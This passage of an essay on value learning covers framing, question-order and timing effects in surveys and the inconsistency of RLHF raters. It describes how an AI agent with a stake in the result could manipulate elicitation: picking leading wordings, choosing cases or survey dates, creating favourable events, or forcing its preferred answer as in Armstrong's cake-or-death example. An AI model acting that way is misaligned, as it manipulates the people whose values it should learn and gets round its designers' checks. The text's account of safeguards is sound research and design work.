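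Other respondents have no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea of non-attitudes to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a direct test described by Kalton and Schuman, Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion, but the share fell to 10% or less when the question offered "no opinion" as a choice. But screening out such people doesn't always change the result. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments with questions of this kind, the split among those who still gave an opinion stayed about the same.

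Respondents can also have reasons for opposing answers. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold a mix of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at the time. An American in 1948 could distrust communists and also believe in treating both sides alike, and the first question affected which of these she thought about. But in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990), Zaller found that changing the frame changed the pattern of support in only two of the four issue areas he tested.

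The idea of constructed preferences comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. It would explain why some people choose A over B when they compare them directly, yet score B higher when they rate each one on a scale.

How a developer should treat the same answers depends on which of these accounts is correct. If a rater prefers reply A to reply B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues regard that as a weak preference for A and think training on it is defensible. The figure means much less if the rater has no view, or if they chose B only when it appeared first on the screen, since a model shouldn't learn to value screen position.

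Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer is the real one. He argues that some Americans presumably had a firm commitment to press freedom or to national security, but most had milder versions of both, and the first question made one of them more prominent. He calls such values underdetermined, because nothing about the person yet fixes the answer. He suspects people rarely notice this, since their values change most easily on the issues they have thought about least. Yet a value that someone holds by accident can become very strong if others attack it. Values about future issues are even less settled, because people will have to fit them into moral ideas that are also changing.

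If he is right, somebody has to choose how to settle these values, and that choice depends on values too. In his example, whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values depends on whether they want it to, and they will probably decide that while sober. A capable agent can exploit this by arranging the circumstances that settle a value, as it can with questions that lead people to form new preferences. But if it ignored all such circumstances, it wouldn't know what to do.

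### When a learner treats the frame as part of the goal

An AI can avoid choosing between conflicting answers by finding a preference that explains all of them. Armstrong describes an AI that is unsure whether people value cake or death and has two ways of asking. A dull question gets the answer "cake", and a seductive one gets "death". If the AI assumes that people are rational, no simple preference for cake or for death fits both answers. But both fit a more complicated preference for cake in worlds where someone asked the dull question and death in worlds where someone asked the seductive one.

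This is a case of overfitting, in which a model fits its data so closely that it treats accidental features as meaningful. The complicated preference predicts everything people say, so more answers of the same kind will only confirm it. Suppose again that the AI can make one cake or cause three deaths. It will score 1 if it asks the dull question and 3 if it asks the seductive one, so it asks the seductive question and causes the three deaths.

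The check for riggable learning wouldn't detect this, just as it wouldn't detect the AI that is certain its goal is to make its teacher smile. Here the reward function is fixed, but it makes the right outcome depend on the question, so the AI manipulates people to make the easier outcome count as the right one.

Telling the AI to treat its own questions as special doesn't help either. A spoken question is a pattern of vibrations in the air, and the AI can include those vibrations in what it thinks people want. Armstrong concludes that the AI must know people are irrational, recognise this situation as an example, and have principles for deciding how to ask. It can't learn those principles from the answers alone, because the overfitted preference fits the answers perfectly.

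Recognising such a situation can be hard. A learner might conclude that some Americans wanted their country to admit communist reporters if an interviewer had just mentioned Russia, which is an absurd view about foreign policy. But perhaps they wanted each country to admit the other's reporters, and the earlier question made them think of a mutual arrangement. In that case, the two question orders led people to consider slightly different proposals, and changing the answer was reasonable. Both explanations fit the same percentages, so choosing between them requires judging what people could sensibly care about.

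### Keeping only the choices that no frame reverses

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that requires no theory of what happens in people's heads. They describe a decision by the set of available options, X, and the frame, d, in which the person chooses. If C(X, d) stands for what the person would choose, then

x ranks above y if y is not in C(X, d) for every X and d in which both x and y are available.

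In other words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

Suppose a council asks a resident what to build on an empty plot. With one wording she prefers a library to a park, and with another she prefers the park. She never chooses a car park over either of them. Both therefore rank above the car park, but neither ranks above the other. The council can rule out the car park without deciding which wording is better, but it still has to choose between the library and the park.

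This ranking has no cycles, so any finite list of options contains at least one that nothing else beats. But it can leave many pairs of options unranked, and considering more frames can remove rankings but never add them. An agent with a stake in the result can use this to give itself more freedom to choose. If it wants to build the car park, it can look for a single frame, however odd, in which the resident picks the car park over both alternatives. Her preference against the car park then no longer counts as a ranking.

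Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, for example when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This can remove an odd frame, but an agent that wants the library could also use it to shift the result, by arguing that the resident misunderstood whichever wording favoured the park. So somebody without a stake in the result should decide which frames count and what evidence of misunderstanding would exclude one.

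### People whose answers depend on the order

For the reporters question, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would give a result only for people who answer the same way in both orders. But each respondent in 1948 heard only one order, so nobody knows which of them would have switched. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck worked out what researchers can still infer from such a survey about people whose answers don't depend on the order.

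Suppose that asking about Russia first can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never a "yes" into a "no". Using Armstrong's figure of 36%, the population then divides as follows:

- 36% say yes even when the communist question comes first, so they would say yes in either order.
- 27% say no even after the question about Russia, so they would say no in either order.
- The remaining 37% say yes only after the question about Russia.

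The share of consistent people who say yes is therefore

36 / (36 + 27) = 57%.

(With the 37% that Stark and colleagues report, the result is 58%.)

The result assumes that question order moves people in only one direction. Suppose instead that 10% of people would say yes when the communist question came first and no after hearing about Russia, perhaps because the mention of Russia irritated them. To produce the same survey results, 26% must always say yes, 17% must always say no, and 47% must switch from no to yes. About 60% of people with consistent answers would then say yes, and the survey results could not be used to tell the two cases apart.

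In another experiment, Smith found signs that the same questions can shift people's answers in opposite directions. Asking people whether they agreed with pessimistic statements, such as the claim that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, lowered their confidence in major companies overall. But among people who agreed with none of the statements, 52% expressed a great deal of confidence when they heard the statements first, compared with 40% when the question about companies came first. These groups had only 68 and 40 people, so chance could explain the difference.

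Even if the one-way assumption holds, the survey still has to do something with the 37%:

| Treatment of the 37% | Result for admitting communist reporters |
|---|---|
| Count their answer when the communist question comes first | 36% in favour |
| Assume they divide like the consistent people | 57% in favour |
| Count their answer after the question about Russia | 73% in favour |
| Report them separately | 36% in favour, 27% against, 37% dependent on order |

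The two results, 36% and 73%, differ by 37 people in every hundred. A majority favours admission if more than 14 of those 37 belong on the "yes" side, but the experiment can't show whether they do. Someone who thinks people should consider fairness before answering has a reason to use the 73%, while someone who wants people's first reaction has a reason to use the 36%.

Using the 57% for everyone assumes that people who switch answers would split the same way as people who don't. Goldin and Reck developed ways to study whether sensitivity to a frame is related to what people prefer, and illustrated them with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. These methods suit cases where the frame hides an existing preference. If Armstrong is right that some people have no preference yet, the methods can't recover one, and the survey's designers have to decide whether to count those people at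 all.

### Inconsistent raters in AI training data

Developers face the same decision when they train a model on people's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues studied it in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

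In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in the main analysis, but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold found 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The researchers don't explain the gap, so the PRISM rate is uncertain. In the main analysis, the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, which suggests the problem isn't limited to a few careless raters.

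Similar items can deserve different scores, so repeated items provide better evidence. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one person rated the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

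The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases. They also used the content of each case to classify it. They reasoned that a greeting gives people no plausible basis for a preference, and they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. The association between greetings and non-attitudes is therefore partly a result of the classification method.

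PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that asked for much the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 comparisons the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software received averages of 48 and 49, although 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, so the increases and decreases must have cancelled out. An agent with a stake in the result could use the reactor wording to shift the average, but the software wording would help it only if it could predict which way each person's score would change.

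The evidence is limited. There were 100 raters and seven pairs of requests, and a single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent. In a follow-up survey of 15 participants, about 13% changed a score by 15 points or more when only the wording changed.

The researchers used another measure of consistency to find that 18.6% of majority verdicts changed when inconsistent raters were excluded. They divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation expected in a random set of that rater's scores. To imitate a small training project, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't show how the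 18.6% follows from these counts.

The more consistent half of raters also rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points, so dropping the other half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. This is a problem for any survey that uses consistent people to represent everyone. A developer who keeps only consistent raters would get a stricter model, and an agent that preferred strict rules could recommend the same filter on the grounds of data quality.

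The measure may also penalise careful people. Someone who gives a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 will have widely varying scores within the theme, but for a good reason. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by these measures would improve the resulting reward model.

They also respond to the objection that better statistics could handle the problem, for example by estimating how noisy each rater is. They agree that such models exist, but argue that a person with no view and a person whose view depends on the wording need different remedies. A developer might exclude the first person and rewrite the question for the second, but a noise estimate treats both as less reliable. They also doubt that inconsistencies average out over many ratings, since some depend on the content and wording.

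Inattention, a simpler explanation, probably accounts for some cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items. Age, education, politics and other traits explained little of it, so developers couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. The researchers suggest repeating a small set of items, because checking every rating would cost too much. They acknowledge that the effect on finished models is unknown.

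Repeating items doesn't reveal when raters consistently interpret the same question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer the same way every time, and their disagreement may look like a difference in values. To detect the different interpretations, researchers have to ask raters how they understand the word, or look for groups whose answers follow different patterns.

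### Choosing a rule before seeing the answers

A survey could instead count whichever answer best predicts what people later choose. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two kinds of evidence this way. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. A language model given a person's choices predicted 74% of their later choices, and one given only the instructions predicted 71%. The difference is small, and the test favoured past choices because the later decisions took the same form. A choice made in one frame may likewise predict later choices in that frame without showing that the frame is the right one.

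Respondents may not be good judges of which answer should count either. Ellis and Huang asked people whether the AI should use their choices or their instructions, and the respondents picked the more accurate option no more often than chance. A respondent can still decide which of her answers she endorses, but the wording of that question can affect her answer too.

The main safeguard is to decide which answers will count before they arrive. Otherwise, an agent with a stake in the result could report any of the figures in the table for 1948 and give a respectable reason for it. The survey's designers can write down in advance which frames count and how they will treat people who answer inconsistently, and later publish the results for each frame along with the combined figure. This prevents the agent from choosing a rule to suit the result, but the designers' rule still reflects a judgment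 about which answers matter.

They can also ask some people both versions, which would show directly who changes their answer. This works for two wordings of a request hidden among many others, but not for the reporters, because once people have heard about both countries, they can't answer either question without the other in mind.

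## Choosing the wording, order and answer options

Some changes to the wording of a survey question shift answers by more than forty percentage points, while others have no measurable effect, and it is hard to tell which is which by reading the questions. So an agent with a stake in the result gains most from choosing the wording when it can test several versions first.

### Words that seem interchangeable

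In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. CBS News reports that 75% would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54% would "forbid" them. An agent that wanted a ban to look popular would ask whether to allow the speeches.

If the two groups held similar views, and nobody would both allow and forbid the speeches, then 54% supported a ban, 25% would allow the speeches, and the other 21% would have said "no" to both questions. Researchers disagree about what these people think. Rugg's explanation, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, ran four experiments with 1,008 German adults and attributed the gap to indifferent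 respondents, who say "no" to both questions because they want neither to forbid something nor to allow it. Holleman, in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concluded that both questions measure the same attitude equally well, but that people translate it into "yes" and "no" differently.

These explanations call for different remedies. If indifferent people cause the gap, an "I don't mind" option should remove much of it. If Holleman is right, that option won't correct the answers of people who do have a view, and the learner has to know that a "no" to forbidding expresses less approval than a "yes" to allowing.

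Schuman and Presser replicated Rugg's result in the 1970s, and other researchers have found a forbid/allow gap in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a larger effect than Rugg did. On other topics, the effect varies greatly in size and sometimes reverses, so an agent couldn't assume that "forbid" would lower support for whatever ban it was asking about.

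The same project also tested two much subtler influences. Earlier experiments had suggested that a picture of the American flag made people's answers more conservative, and that a faint image of money made them more favourable to the existing social system. Neither effect replicated reliably, so an agent that relied on the published literature would adopt some methods that don't work.

### Twenty years of two wordings

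The General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984 it has given randomly chosen respondents different names for the same areas of spending. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined fifteen of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. A positive figure below means that more people said "too little" with the standard wording than with the alternative.

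| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | −4.0 |
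| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | −1.3 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | +1.0 |
| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | +0.3 |
| The space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

(Smith's text gives different figures for education and foreign aid, but his yearly results agree with the ones here.)

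Five of the eleven differences are below 1.5 points. Phrases that promise an improvement usually attract more support, but "improving the nation's education system" attracted less than "education" alone. "Foreign aid" did no worse than "assistance to other countries", though someone who hadn't seen the results might well have expected it to.

The welfare gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in every survey, but some other wording effects changed. The advantage of "halting the rising crime rate" fell from 12.3 points in 1994 to 4.6 in 2004. Smith suggests this may be because more people noticed that crime was no longer rising. The drug wording made a difference of 16.5 points in 1984 and almost no difference in 1990. An informed learner that still used the 1984 correction in 1990 would have been off by about 17 points. So designers can't rely indefinitely on a single measurement of a frame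 effect.

In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Smith asked why the welfare gap is so large. In the 1985 survey, 64.7% said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while 19.3% said so about welfare. Racial attitudes correlated about equally strongly with answers to both wordings, so the theory that "welfare" served as a code word for race doesn't explain the difference. But people who wanted less spending on welfare tended to think their own taxes were too high, whereas those who wanted less spending on the poor were slightly less likely to think so. Smith concluded that "welfare" also makes people think of waste, and perhaps of bureaucracy.

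If so, the two questions are about slightly different things, and someone can consistently want more help for the poor and less welfare. A learner would be wrong to treat either answer as a person's view of the whole subject. Smith warned that a politician who saw only the welfare figure might decide that cuts were safe, while an official who saw only the other figure might think existing programmes were popular. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* describes the same difference in the 2010 survey. Smith lists similar pairs: 46% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in "colleges" but 29% in "professors", and 48% in "the military" but 21% in "military leaders".

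### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) gave two groups of students numerically identical choices in different words. Both groups imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. The other group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a one-third chance that nobody would, and only 22% took the certain option.

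An agent that finds cautious plans easier to carry out would describe the options by how many people are saved, and one that prefers gambles would describe them by how many die. The framing effect also appeared in Klein and colleagues' replication, at about half its original size. David Mandel (2014) argued that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option look better than it is, and he found no effect when the descriptions said "exactly". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) removed the ambiguity in their own experiments and still found the effect. Precise wording is easy to use and does no harm, but designers shouldn't count on it to remove the effect.

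### Answer options

People also tend to agree with the statements they are given. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. About 57% of a second group agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame. If the two groups were alike, at least one person in six would have agreed with both. An agent could therefore gain support by wording the statement in favor of its preferred result. Asking people to choose between the two positions removes this advantage.

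Leaving an answer off the list can have a much larger effect. Schuman and Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list of answers, but about 5% gave that kind of answer when they had to use their own words. The list may have reminded people of something they do care about, or they may have settled for the best option on offer. Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but somebody then has to sort the replies into categories, and an AI with a stake in the result could bias the sorting.

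Offering "don't know" keeps some people without opinions from inventing them, as the experiments on obscure laws showed. But it also lets people who do have opinions skip the question. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found that people with less education chose "no opinion" more often, that people generally chose it more often late in an interview, and that leaving it out didn't make answers less consistent over time. Suppose 100 people divide evenly on a proposal, and 15 supporters and 5 opponents choose "don't know". Support among those who still answer is then 35 out of 80, or 44%. An agent that knew which side was less sure could offer the option to reduce that side's share of the answers. Reporting the "don't know" answers separately at least lets readers see how many there were.

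### Whether firm views resist

In a series of national survey experiments, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) found that people who felt strongly about an issue, thought it important or were certain of their view were, for the most part, just as susceptible to these effects as everyone else. The main exception was the middle option, which attracted people with weaker views. The overall finding fits poorly with the idea that indifferent respondents produce the forbid/allow gap, unless people can care a great deal about a subject and still be indifferent to a particular ban.

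Question order can also affect answers about contested moral subjects. Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, and 48% when it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby. A common explanation is that wanting no more children seems a weaker reason when compared with a serious defect. When Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in several countries, the effect appeared even in some countries that didn't meet the condition this explanation requires. They also found that order effects were no weaker among more educated people.

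In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas, in different orders, to several hundred professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair came from the trolley problem, where killing one person saves several others. People who first consider pushing someone in front of the train tend to judge diverting the train more harshly afterwards. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups, even though the philosophers had far more relevant training.

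In a 2015 study, the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they had already held a stable opinion. So an AI should still run the wording checks when its respondents are experts or say they are sure. The dilemmas were hypothetical, however, so the study doesn't show that order would affect a commitment someone has lived by for years.

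### Choosing the cases

An agent that generalises from a few cases can also shift the result by choosing which questions to ask, even if every question is fair, as in Armstrong's trolley example. In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, about 85% of people thought it permissible to divert the train, and about 12% thought it permissible to push someone in front of it. A learner that asked only about diverting could conclude that people accept harm to a few if it saves more, while one that asked only about pushing could conclude that they don't.

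Suppose an AI that plans hospital services has a list of twenty such dilemmas. Ten resemble diverting the train and get 85% approval, and the other ten resemble pushing and get 12%. Average approval over the whole list is 48.5%. If the AI fills a short survey with diverting cases and pushing cases in a ratio of four to one, average approval is

0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 12 = 70.4%,

and if it reverses the ratio, average approval is 26.6%. It hasn't changed a word, so an informed learner that corrects for leading questions would find nothing to correct.

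Asking people for the general rule instead doesn't help. In the 2012 study, the order in which philosophers saw the dilemmas also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. An agent could show people the cases that favour its preferred principle and then openly ask whether they accept it.

One safeguard is to have someone else draw the cases at random from a fixed list, and to test the resulting rule on cases the learner didn't use. The list is hard to write because there is no census of moral situations like the one a pollster can use to draw a fair sample of adults. The hospital's managers could build a list from decisions the AI will face, in proportion to how often they arise. Rare cases with terrible consequences would then hardly appear, so the managers would have to add some deliberately and say how much weight they carry.

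### Changing how raters judge

Developers who train models on people's ratings have started to deliberately use the effect that questions have on answers. An RLHF algorithm assumes a preference model, which is a rule for how people's underlying goals produce their choices. If people choose in some other way, the algorithm learns the wrong goals. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better model of people, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model.

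They worked mainly with two preference models. In the partial return model, people prefer the clip that collects more points. In the regret model, they prefer the clip in which the driver's decisions are closer to the best ones available. For example, a car in their driving game starts five moves from the fifty-point goal. In clip A it makes three moves straight towards the goal and collects −3. In clip B it makes three moves the other way, picks up a coin and collects −2. B is better by one point on partial return. But the best total from the start was 45, which A can still reach, while B can now reach only 40, so A is better by five points on regret. Using the formula for comparisons given earlier, an algorithm that assumes partial return predicts that people will choose B 73% of the time, and one that assumes regret predicts that they will choose A more than 99% of the time.

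In the main experiments, a control group answered a plain question, which in most versions was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers then varied what other groups saw, learned or read:

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score under the chosen model | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to judge by the chosen model | 10 | Significant | Significant |
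| Train them in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

The question was changed to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favour partial return, and to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favour regret. In the experiment that displayed scores, participants' choices moved towards whichever score was on the screen, even though nobody told them to use it. Training people to follow the regret model didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation tired them out. The control group's choices in that experiment already fitted the regret model fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

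A further experiment added tunnels that sent the car to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to try to shift people towards a third model, which counts where the car ends up as well as the points it collects. Choices did not move significantly towards that model, but they did move significantly towards the regret model. Because a question designed for one effect can produce another, an agent would need trial runs before it could rely on wording of this kind.

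There is a good case for calling this better measurement. "Prefer" is vague when someone looks at a lucky but foolish move, and a more specific question tells the rater which judgment to report. The researchers had also taught everyone the same scoring rules, so they could check the result against a known standard. In most of the experiments, reward functions learned from the altered answers produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. (Training people to judge by partial return made the learned rewards worse, even though their answers fitted the model better.)

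The same facts can also support calling it steering, because the researchers chose the target and then looked for conditions that would produce it. They note that a developer might want people to follow a particular model because it makes the algorithm simpler or easier to prove things about, which benefits the developer rather than the rater. Outside a game, nobody has a table of correct rewards to check the answers against. If a company asked which of two chatbot replies had "better immediate outcomes", it could get a highly rated model that pleases users now but serves them badly later.

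In the experiments, the measurement interpretation is more convincing because the goal was fixed and the researchers could test whether they had recovered it. It doesn't necessarily apply to ratings of real AI systems, where the designer's choice of question may help decide what the goal is. Telling people what their ratings are for can also change how they rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

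### An attempt to break a survey result

Researchers can test how much a result depends on its wording by having someone try to overturn it. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 workers in the United States about moral disagreements and how society should settle them. The respondents disagreed strongly about questions such as abortion, but generally approved of settling them through democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts or long reflection. They still approved when told to assume that the process would reach the opposite of their own view. The researchers took this as evidence that people might accept an AI aligned to such a process more readily than one aligned to any particular person's beliefs.

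In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe randomly assigned different versions of the questions. Answers changed little when they reversed the order of "agree" and "disagree", or asked how good the outcome would be instead of whether people agreed. They then wrote versions meant to lower agreement. Approval fell when they spelled out that the process would contradict the respondent's view on abortion, said that the decision-makers held different political or moral views, or reminded people that humans have flaws. It fell much further when they replaced wise and benevolent future humans with wise and benevolent AIs, although this comparison was between new respondents and those of the first survey.

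The ordinary rewordings support the original result. The hostile versions are harder to interpret because most of them also add information. For example, people may reasonably trust a process less when they learn that their opponents will run it. An agent that wanted people to hand decisions over to such a process would leave those details out, and could defend its short, neutral question as good practice. Publishing the approval figure next to the lowest one a critic could obtain would show readers how much the result depends on what the question omits.

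### Taking the choice away from the agent

Most of the experiments described above used split ballots, in which chance decides who gets which wording. A survey can use the same design as a safeguard. With the 1985 figures, an agent that controlled the wording could report that either 65% or 19% of Americans wanted more spending. If half the respondents hear each version, the combined figure is 42% whatever the agent wants, though that isn't the true level of support in any deeper sense.

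This reduces precision. A survey of 1,000 people with one wording has a margin of error of about 3 points. If half the respondents get each of two wordings, the margin is about 4.4 points for each half and about 6 for the difference between them. Most of the gaps in the General Social Survey table are too small for a single survey of that size to detect reliably. Smith could measure gaps of about one point only because he had 29,300 respondents.

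The agent also must not control the randomisation or the list of wordings. If it can propose versions, it can add several that favour its side. If it sees results broken down by version, it learns which wordings favour its side most. The designers can have people with opposing interests write the list, and can withhold the breakdown from the part of the system that chooses questions. But these restrictions also stop an honest agent from adapting its wording to clear up a misunderstanding or to ask about whatever it is least sure of.

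Testing by an outside body can catch leading wording. In Britain, the independent Electoral Commission assesses whether voters will understand a proposed referendum question and whether it favours one side. For the 2014 vote on Scottish independence, the Scottish government proposed "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission tested this on members of the public and concluded that "Do you agree" could lead people towards "yes". It recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the government accepted the change.

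For the 2016 vote on the European Union, the government proposed to ask whether the United Kingdom should remain a member, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. The Electoral Commission objected in 2015 that the question named only one of the two outcomes and made "yes" the answer for that side. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing the answers with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". Parliament adopted this version.

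In both cases the side that proposed the question also wanted to win, and a body without a stake changed wording that, judging by earlier research on people's tendency to agree, would probably have helped that side. Nobody knows whether the changes affected either result, because all voters in each referendum saw the same ballot paper. "No" won in Scotland by about 55% to 45%, and "Leave" won by 52% to 48%. The Commission also changed its own judgment. When it tested wordings for an earlier bill in 2013, it offered the yes-or-no question about remaining as one of two options, but in 2015 it advised against that question.

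An assessment of this kind typically takes about twelve weeks, which is reasonable for one question that millions of people will answer. An AI that writes thousands of questions a day can't wait that long for each. An outside body could test a few templates and let the AI fill in the subject, but "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" fit the same template, so the body would also have to approve the name used for each subject.

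## Choosing when to ask and when to stop

Even when an outside body has approved the question, an agent may be able to choose when people answer it. Armstrong's list of tactics included waiting until respondents are especially tired or alert. News events can also change opinions, sometimes substantially. People answer hard questions differently from one session to the next for no visible reason, and over longer periods their values can change permanently.

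### Tiredness, mood and hunger

Long questionnaires wear people out. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak (2009) varied whether blocks of questions came early or late in an online survey. When questions came late, people answered them faster, wrote less and gave more uniform ratings. An agent could use this to protect a weak proposal by putting it in a long grid near the end, next to popular ones. People who tick the same column all the way down will give it the same score as the popular ones.

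Fatigue doesn't damage every survey, though. Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Andrew Daly (2012) looked for it in several surveys that asked people to make a series of choices, and found no clear rise in random error as the tasks went on.

The evidence that mood changes survey answers is weaker than its reputation. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983) telephoned fewer than a hundred people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. If this effect were reliable, an AI could use the weather forecast to choose survey dates that favored the result it wanted. But Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they responded. Most weather conditions were unrelated to life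 satisfaction, and the remaining effects were tiny.

A well-known study of judges has faced similar doubts. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined about 1,100 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break and were less likely to get parole anyway. Andreas Glöckner (2016) added that favourable rulings take longer. He showed by simulation that judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce part of the drop even if hunger had no effect on them.

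An AI that studies its own survey records could make the same mistake. If people approve of its plans more often before noon, it may just be reaching retired people in the morning and office workers in the evening. It could still exploit the pattern, because it only needs to know that morning surveys get more approval.

### After the news

Events can have much larger effects. In Gallup's polls, 51% of Americans approved of President George W. Bush's performance just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 86% approved a few days afterwards. Support for stricter laws on gun sales rose from 43% in October 2011 to 58% in December 2012, just after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and had fallen to 49% by October 2013. An agent that wanted stricter laws could have shown a clear majority by asking in December 2012, and one that opposed them could have avoided a majority by waiting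 until the following October.

The shooting may have made people think about something they already cared about, and they may have been right to give it more weight, so the December answer isn't necessarily an error. But an agent that chose the survey date to get a particular answer would be steering the result, whichever answer is better.

When an event happens in the middle of a survey, researchers sometimes measure its effect by comparing people who answered before it with people who answered after. Jordi Muñoz, Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Enrique Hernández (2020) warn that the two groups may differ in other ways, partly because interviewers reach some kinds of people sooner than others. An agent can exploit these effects without measuring them accurately, by keeping a questionnaire ready and sending it out when the news is favourable. If it runs a service, it can also create small favourable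 events, such as a week of unusually punctual buses just before it surveys the passengers.

### The same choice on another day

Answers also vary when nothing relevant seems to have happened. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order.

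When one patient had an obvious claim, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided participants, they went against their own usual choice about 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

Accidental responses probably don't explain much of this. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. People were least consistent on the hardest decisions, where the priorities implied by their other choices favored the two patients almost equally. Those are also the decisions a learner most needs, because they show where a person's judgment switches from one patient to the other.

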